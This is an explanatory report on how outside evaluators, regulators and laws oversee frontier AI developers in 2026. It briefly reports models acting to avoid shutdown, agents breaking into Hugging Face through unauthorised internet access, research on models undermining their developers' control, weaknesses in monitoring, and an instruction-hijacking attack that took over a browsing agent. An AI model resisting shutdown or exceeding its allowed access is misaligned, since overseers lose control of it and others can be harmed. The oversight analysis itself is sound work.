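Outside evaluators can look for dangers that a company's own staff have missed, but they need the company's permission to study an unreleased model or its training records, and the company sets the conditions. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR this access. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all test or study AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has also tested unreleased models since 2024, mostly without embedding its staff.

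### Five tests of independence

An evaluator's independence depends on who pays, who chooses the questions, what the evaluator may see, what it may publish and what happens if it objects.

| Test | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four embedded assessors | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | METR takes no fee | METR and Transluce take no fee; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing | The UK government |
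| Who chooses the questions? | METR can assess risks, incidents and safety practices generally | OpenAI and each assessor agree a scope in advance | The institute, within what each company agrees to |
| What may the evaluator see? | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture | Selected models, records and staff | Some unreleased models, including versions with safeguards removed |
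| What may it publish? | Its own findings; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories | Its own findings; OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays | Some results; the testing agreements are not public |
| What happens if it objects? | It can criticise the redactions publicly | Transluce can go to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee; Transluce and Apollo can describe the limits publicly | It can warn the company and ministers |

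These evaluators are most independent financially. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although the companies give it access to models and free use of them. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also requires its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. Goodfire is closer to a contractor, since it will use its own platform to debug OpenAI's training runs and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

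A company can influence an evaluator without paying a fee. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the people able to do this work often have worked, or will work, for an AI laboratory. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which should help. The UK institute is publicly funded, but the government it belongs to signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 to explore using their AI in public services. A government that wants a company's products and investment may try to avoid a public dispute with it.

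OpenAI kept much more control over the questions than Anthropic did. METR will study misbehaviour in one training run at OpenAI, the company's largest use of reinforcement learning so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than what METR proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to look for models that undermine their developers' control during training, testing and internal use. By December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports. Finding no problems in one part of one training run would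 reveal little about the rest. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six METR staff at Anthropic have company laptops, desks and internal tools, and can publish without prior approval. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. The company withholds details of model architecture because evaluators may also work with its competitors. That is a fair commercial reason, but architecture can matter for safety. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in internal numbers and less in readable text, software that monitors the text would catch less. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

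At OpenAI, Apollo's team can discuss the work freely only with employees the company has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, it must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Even so, OpenAI would know about the conversation before an unapproved employee could share bad news. Few employees are likely to approach the assessors under that rule after the company dismissed three safety researchers over confidentiality in 2026.

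Publication terms have improved since the summer. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. Anthropic now has no veto over METR's reports. METR can also say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, and only METR is in the top one. Middle-tier evaluators get less access but can also publish without the company's approval. Lowest-tier evaluators, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, still need permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

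OpenAI's new terms leave larger gaps. Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came mainly from a model OpenAI did not intend to release, so an assessor on these terms could not have told the public what it found in that model. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). But it can withhold data for security reasons or to protect intellectual property, and an assessor who hasn't seen the data will find it hard to prove that the stated reason is a pretext.

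Transluce has the clearest route for raising objections. It can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, or raise a concern with the committee directly. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings and can stop a product's release, so it could act on a serious finding even if the public never saw it. Press accounts of METR's arrangement at Anthropic mention no similar route to the company's board or trust.

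### What the access has produced

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the longest record of what evaluators can get with a company's permission. For a pilot in October 2025, METR (2025) and Anthropic both revised their documents several times, and METR found the redactions in the public report justified on balance. In March 2026, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and assessed the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them. For a later review of a section on AI that automates AI research, Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR expected Anthropic to make the changes to its public report that the updated review anticipated (METR, 2026). An outsider with only the published report could have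 criticised it, but would have had little chance of getting such answers or changes.

On 20 October 2026 METR published a more critical review of Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. It also called Anthropic's report “far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment”, and METR was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic is working to make its models more capable, so a later review could reach a worse conclusion even if the safeguards were equally good.

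Some of METR's evidence for that review remains private. Anthropic had left some examples out of its public report, and those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't judge how strong this private evidence is. The review also appeared five days after Anthropic announced the six-person team, so METR probably did much of the work under its earlier, more limited access.

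METR also compared companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR stated that the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or the main finding.

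In October METR also reported gaps in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its article *How we detect frontier model misalignment*.

An evaluator with good access may still not have enough time. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They first had two days there and eventually six, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having significantly worse judgment than human researchers. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. These admissions weaken any claim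 that the investigators would have found everything important.

Government testers have found flaws that companies then fixed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and uses software for its users. The testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the weaknesses useless to an attacker. But when they combined the weaknesses with a trick that hijacks the agent's instructions, they took control in about half of their attempts, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

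The UK institute focused on safeguards against biological misuse. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of models with some protections removed, internal policy documents, and the reasoning of the models it uses to detect misuse. The institute submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI made changes in response, including retraining a model. Nobody could have done this work through the public website. But OpenAI wanted these flaws fixed as much as the testers did, so the cases don't show how it would treat a finding that would force it to cancel a major release.

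### Whether permission makes evaluators deferential

An evaluator that needs the company's permission has reasons to avoid upsetting it. The evaluator may want an invitation to study the next model, and it has spent months learning the company's systems. The company can also replace a difficult evaluator with an easier one. These pressures can affect what an evaluator asks for even if the company never makes a threat.

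The conclusions published in 2026 don't look deferential. METR strongly criticised Anthropic's report, and Apollo publicly complained about OpenAI during its pilot. Transluce said before starting that its access was “not comparable” to an employee's. All three probably hope to keep working with the companies they criticised.

The conditions that evaluators accept are better evidence of deference. Apollo went ahead with a pilot even though, by its own account, the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, recalled watching outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had already promised them access like an employee's. Balesni has a grievance against the company, but his account fits the terms that Apollo and Transluce have published. An evaluator that refuses poor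 terms gets no access, so it has a good reason to accept them and hope for better ones next time.

Evaluators who refused to work with companies would avoid this pressure, but they would have much less to study. METR has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba without their involvement, because anyone can download the weights. Such tests can show what a model is able to do, but not whether the developer monitors its own agents, which warnings staff raised during training or what the company left out of a risk report. The Anthropic and OpenAI findings of October 2026 concerned this kind of information, which METR could not have obtained without permission.

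On this evidence, evaluations done with a company's permission are useful as long as readers know the terms of access. A harsh finding from an embedded evaluator deserves a lot of weight because the evaluator had reasons to soften it, while a reassuring one deserves less, particularly when the company chose the scope.

### Bank examiners and financial auditors

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks, but admitted the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is legal power. In the United States, federal examiners can inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agency can order the bank to stop a dangerous practice, fine it or remove its executives. METR works under a contract, and although some laws now call for outside assessment of AI companies, its staff at Anthropic have no public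 authority to compel an answer.

Rosenbacke and colleagues identify three things that bank supervisors have and embedded evaluators lack: income that the bank can't cut off, a known series of steps from a question to a warning to an order, and the power to act at the end of those steps. Banks do pay for much of their own supervision, but the fees are compulsory, so a bank can't withhold payment over a finding it dislikes. METR avoids the risk of losing income by taking no fee, but Anthropic could still end its access, which METR needs more than it needs Anthropic's money.

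Bank examiners and AI evaluators also differ in what they can tell the public. Bank examiners keep nearly all their findings about a particular bank confidential, which is tolerable because they can force the bank to change. METR's main power is to publish, so a redaction that would hardly matter to a bank examiner can remove much of METR's influence. The public may not press a company to fix a problem people don't know about.

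"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and that METR's six evaluators will spend much of their time just keeping up with internal documents. He still preferred the arrangement to none, and suggested judging it by whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models improve.

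Legal powers do not prevent deference, though. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. He found that its staff had often been too deferential to the banks they supervised. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Credit Suisse, which collapsed in 2023 after the Swiss regulator had worried about it for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest ones. If officials with legal powers can hesitate for years, evaluators without them will probably find it even harder to confront a company.

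Financial auditors are less financially independent than METR, because the companies they check pay them. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding its debts, and Andersen collapsed soon after. But auditors have legal duties that an embedded evaluator does not. A US auditor who finds signs of illegal conduct at a listed company must report it to the company's management and directors. If they don't deal with a serious case, the auditor may have to make sure that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, learns of it. Auditors who do careless work can face lawsuits and lose the right to audit listed companies.

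Auditors also have detailed accounting rules to check against, but nobody has written equivalent rules for deciding whether a developer could lose control of its agents. Transluce will report its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from an association of AI evaluators. The standard will help readers compare how much access different evaluators had, but it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk.

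A contract can sometimes give an overseer real power. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks belonged to a clearing house, which settled payments between them. It examined members when rumours spread, published what it found, and suspended or expelled those that failed. The banks had agreed to this arrangement among themselves, and statutes later replaced it. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the example to argue that AI companies could begin in the same way. But a bank expelled from the clearing house lost a service it needed, whereas a developer that ended its agreement with METR would lose little beyond some public trust. Ending the agreement would have more serious consequences if cloud providers, insurers or large customers refused to deal with a developer that had no independent supervisor. However, Amazon and Google are cloud providers that have invested in Anthropic,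 so they would put their own investments at risk by threatening to refuse it service.

### What a checkable answer would contain

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to state publicly who can say no to a dangerous decision. They would accept an answer only if it names the person responsible for the decision and gives the date the arrangement took effect, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or has tested under independent observation. A company that has never used or tested its stop could still pass by saying so.

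The late-2026 arrangements only partly meet this standard. Both companies have given dates, but neither has named the person who must respond if an embedded evaluator reports a serious danger. OpenAI's safety committee has a known chair, Zico Kolter, but the authority belongs to the committee, whereas Rosenbacke and colleagues want a person who must later explain the decision.

The size of METR's team doesn't show how many decisions someone challenged, how many changed as a result or how long the checking took. Transluce will come closest to providing these figures when it reports which of its access requests OpenAI approved or declined. METR can't stop anything at either company. The foundation's committee can stop a release, but there is no published case in which it has used or tested that power.

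The paper's main proposal is to turn evaluators into supervisors. All participating companies would pay into a common fund, so none would pay its own supervisor directly. A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a deadline at each step. The supervisor could stop three kinds of action: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting agents work outside a closed test environment. The last power might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but only if someone had told the supervisor about the agents' unauthorised internet use in May.

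Companies would also publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. In an invented example, a developer finishes a new model every four months and one team needs six months to review each. A year after finishing the first model, the developer would have four models and the team would have reviewed two. After two years, the totals would be seven and four. More evaluators working in parallel could clear the backlog, but each model would still be six months old by the time its review was finished. The paper doesn't treat any particular ratio as safe, because a review's speed doesn't determine its quality. Under its proposal, companies would state in advance which checks they must complete before taking the next step.

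Without any new law, a company could now do much of this, including publishing its decision-makers' names and its two timings and signing a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop its work. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that such a contract is weakest when a stop would be expensive, because the developer could withdraw or move the work elsewhere. They therefore propose that the stops take effect only after several companies have signed, and they expect legislation to be needed eventually. They also disclose that three of them work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they could benefit if companies adopted the idea. Others can still easily apply their standard by checking whether a company has published a name, a date, a number and the record of a stop.

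## What can governments require of a company that holds such a system?

A developer can't opt out of a law the way it can end a contract that lets an outsider stop its work. Since 2023, governments have tried applying several kinds of law to frontier developers, most of which legislators wrote for other purposes, such as keeping markets competitive, informing investors or protecting military supplies. Congress had passed no general safety law for frontier AI by December 2026, so American developers were subject to a few state laws and to federal officials using older powers.

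### Merger control

A competition authority can block a merger, unwind it or attach conditions, but usually only if one company gains enough influence over another. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can act when a company gains "material influence" over another's policy, which it can do with far less than half the shares. The target must also be big enough in Britain, measured by its sales or by the two companies' combined share of a market. The CMA looked at five AI deals involving the large cloud companies and intervened in none.

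| Deal | CMA decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral, a French developer | May 2024: outside its powers | Microsoft had not gained material influence |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024: outside its powers | Anthropic's British sales were no more than £70 million, and the combined market share was under 25% |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024: outside its powers | Google had not gained material influence |
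| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025: outside its powers | Microsoft had had material influence since 2019 and had not moved up to actual control |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024: a merger, but cleared | Hiring the team and licensing its technology counted as a merger, but Inflection was a weak competitor |

The European Commission can review a deal under its merger rules only if one company gains decisive influence over another on a lasting basis, a stricter test than material influence. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft had not gained such influence over OpenAI. Several EU countries also asked the Commission to examine Microsoft's deal with Inflection, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled that countries could not refer deals to it that they had no power to review themselves.

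American law gives the government broader power in principle, because it can challenge any purchase of shares that may substantially lessen competition, without proving that the buyer gains control. But buyers of non-voting shares generally don't have to notify the government first, so officials must find such deals themselves and prove the harm in court. The FTC chose to study the cloud partnerships, and its commissioners voted 5–0 to let staff publish the results. By August 2025 the study's significance was uncertain, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), because the new administration cared more about American dominance in AI. In its case against Google's search business, the Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic, but dropped the request in March 2025 after Anthropic objected.

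None of this forced a sale, though it probably affected how the companies arranged their deals. Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board while British, European and American officials were examining the partnership, and Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. Such terms make a competition authority less likely to object, but they also leave fewer outsiders able to overrule the developer's managers. Competition officials have no particular reason to mind that, because their job is to make sure customers have a choice, and customers can have a choice even if every developer is reckless.

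At least one of these gaps no longer applies to Anthropic. Its revenue is about $68 billion a year, so it would almost certainly exceed the threshold in the British sales test, now £100 million, if a sponsor sought more influence today.

### Safety laws in California, New York and Europe

Three laws deal with frontier models directly. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their developers until 2 August 2026. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU rules. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

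| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | A model trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue over $500 million | Much the same | A model trained with over 10^25 operations, or one the Commission designates |
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Sent to the Commission; a summary published if needed to reduce risk |
| Serious incidents | Reported within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Reported within 72 hours | Under the Code, first reported within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
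| Internal use | Risk summaries sent to the state, normally every three months | Covered by the framework | Largely outside the law if the model never reaches the market |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle the gravest risks; an anonymous channel | No special section; general labour law applies | General EU protection, extended to the AI Act in August 2026 |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
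| Power to withdraw a model | No | No | Yes |

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risk and to follow them, and the state's attorney general can sue if they don't. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread an ambiguous passage. Because SB 53 took effect in 2026, the dispute is about whether OpenAI broke the law as well as whether it kept its word. But it is harder to show that a company has violated a vague or undemanding framework, and the law sets no minimum level of safety.

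Of the three, only California requires companies to report regularly on internal use, but OpenAI might still not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. Under California's SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute each of those conditions. The 15-day reporting deadline starts when the company discovers the incident, so it would not have shortened the eight weeks OpenAI took to understand what its agents were doing. Outsiders will learn little from the reports, because the law exempts them from public-records requests and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

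In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and only when they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They don't protect a safety researcher who takes the same concern to a journalist or to an outside evaluator such as METR.

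The American fines are small for companies of this size. Anthropic took in about $1 million every eight minutes between July and September 2026. At that pace, a European fine of 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion, which could matter to it. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model itself and order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It has held these powers for four months, and nobody yet knows whether it would use the strongest of them against a product that European businesses rely on.

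The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the largest fines from $30 million to $3 million.

### What falls below the compute thresholds

Kaplan has said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which would put them below the American threshold. They could still be far above the European one, which a company with 30,000 H100 chips would reach in about ten days of training.

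| Operations used in training | European duties | California and New York duties for that model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 to 10^25 | Documentation and copyright; safety duties only if the Commission designates the model | None |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | Safety duties, unless the developer shows that the model poses no systemic risk | None |
| Over 10^26 | The same | Yes, with most duties limited to large developers |

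SB 53 covers Anthropic if it has trained, or started to train, even one model using more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic has published a compliance framework under the law, so it evidently expects to be covered. The law's whistleblower protections apply to its staff whichever model they work on. But the model-specific duties, such as publishing a report at release and reporting incidents, do not apply to models below the threshold. Anthropic publishes detailed reports on these models anyway, and California could not penalise it under SB 53 if it stopped.

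How much this matters depends on which models are the exceptions. Anthropic has not said whether Mythos and Fable used more than 10^26 operations. If they did, as Nesov claims, the law covers the models most likely to be dangerous and leaves out the rest, much as its drafters intended. If they didn't, some of the most capable models of 2026 were outside it.

Compute is a sensible basis for a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the first training run, so developers can't avoid the threshold by moving work to a later stage. But as methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. If, hypothetically, they needed a third as much each year as the year before, a model that took 10^26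 operations in 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2027 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2028, which would put it under the European threshold too.

California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, starting by 1 January 2027. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh define frontier AI by capability and set no compute threshold. Their definition would still work as methods improved, but a developer might not know until late in training whether the rules applied to it. A threshold based on a company's total spending on compute would be easier to apply and less likely to become outdated, although it would miss a small developer that found a much cheaper method.

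### What Anthropic had to tell investors

Securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe its business, finances, ownership and main risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. The regulator checks whether the disclosure is adequate and doesn't judge whether the business is safe or wise.

Anthropic's October 2026 filing devoted about 94 pages to risks, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The company warned that its models might act in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" and disclosed that some had acted to avoid being shut down. It also warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more damage than it could insure against.

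Companies list remote dangers partly because investors who were warned will find it harder to sue, so this warning isn't an admission that a catastrophe is likely. But the point about insurance matters to people who own no shares. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so once the company's own money ran out, victims or taxpayers would bear the remaining cost. An insurer that expected to pay would also have a reason to inspect the company's safeguards, but the largest risks may have no insurer.

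Disclosure law is much stricter about companies' finances than about their models. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion came from accounting changes linked to the company's rising value. There are no audited figures for how often its models misbehave. As a listed company, Anthropic must now disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. A near miss that causes no losses may never qualify. OpenAI had not listed its shares by early December, so it did not have even these duties.

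### The defence department and Anthropic

The headline *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) places the federal government among the main risks in Anthropic's filing. By then the company had been fighting the US defence department (which the administration calls the Department of War) for eight months.

The department had used a special version of Claude since March 2025. That autumn it told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not see directly how the department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these limits. Once a customer runs a model on systems the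 developer can't reach, the developer loses much of its practical control.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats conflicted, because the first implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to use and the second that the government needed it.

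Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even for civilian work. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
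| What the person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |

The California judge found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The only written justification was a four-page memo, which officials produced after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The government had also dropped its main claim, that Anthropic could interfere with the model through a back door. The judge accepted that the department could choose any supplier, but not that it could cut a critic off from unrelated business. She issued a permanent injunction, according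 to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

The Washington court read the second law much more broadly. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority treated Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as "manipulating" the product. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." They also attributed the designation to a failed contract negotiation rather than to Anthropic's public statements, which is hard to reconcile with the California ruling. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought that "manipulate", in a list with sabotage and malice, had to mean something hostile or deceptive.

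The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, made a serious argument for the government's side: decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold or limit critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Voters did not choose Amodei, and few people would want a company to decide during a war which orders its product will follow. But the department could have met that concern by buying from another supplier, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

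The majority's reading has wider consequences because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud provider that cuts off customers for not paying would now be a supply-chain risk too. Seventeen former national-security officials told the court that no company could keep a safety commitment if the department could designate it a supply-chain risk over any safeguard the department disliked (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as open in mid-November. The government replied that the case raised no broadly significant legal question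 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018.

The remaining ban is much narrower than the one Trump and Hegseth announced. It covers the department's own systems and contractors' work for it, but other federal agencies are free to use Claude. Anthropic's reported value passed $900 billion during the dispute, and the Washington court mentioned this when it doubted that the designation had hurt the company's reputation. A smaller developer with one large government contract might have had to give in.

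### Export limits on Mythos and Fable

On Friday 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. No American safety law provides for such an order. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at such short notice, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

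The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and hosts. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials. This is the closest a sponsor has yet come to acting as a check on a developer, though Amazon went to the government rather than using a right in its contract. Amazon also sells competing models, so its motives are open to question, but it stood to lose money if Anthropic did badly.

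It is unclear whether the danger justified the order. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said that models already on sale could do the same things. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, it also argued that recalling models for flaws like this one would essentially stop all new releases. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, reports that at least one security researcher who saw the work thought it was defensive research, not a way around the safeguards. In his letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

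The legal basis was also new. Export rules were made for things that cross a border, such as a machine or a file, but here the weights stayed where they were and people sent questions to them. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes as novel both the department's claim to control a model and its claim that giving access counts as an export. The dispute ended before a court could test either claim. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, and on 30 June the department lifted the limits on both models after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

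The episode lasted 18 days and left no public rule for the next developer to follow. Hoefer worries that a series of such letters could become a rule in practice without any debate. The episode may already have changed how developers behave. On the day Lutnick eased the limits, another developer announced that it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and had shared the partners' names with officials.

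### The request to pause cryptography research

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, has gone further without issuing a public order. OpenAI, Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration then asked them to pause the work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear was that China might steal the results.

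On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. The technical chief of Britain's cyber-security agency, which the NSA had briefed, called the discovery new and valid (Constantin, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, 2026). The companies will not publish their methods, but they appear to be continuing the tests. They argued that “slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries” (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026).

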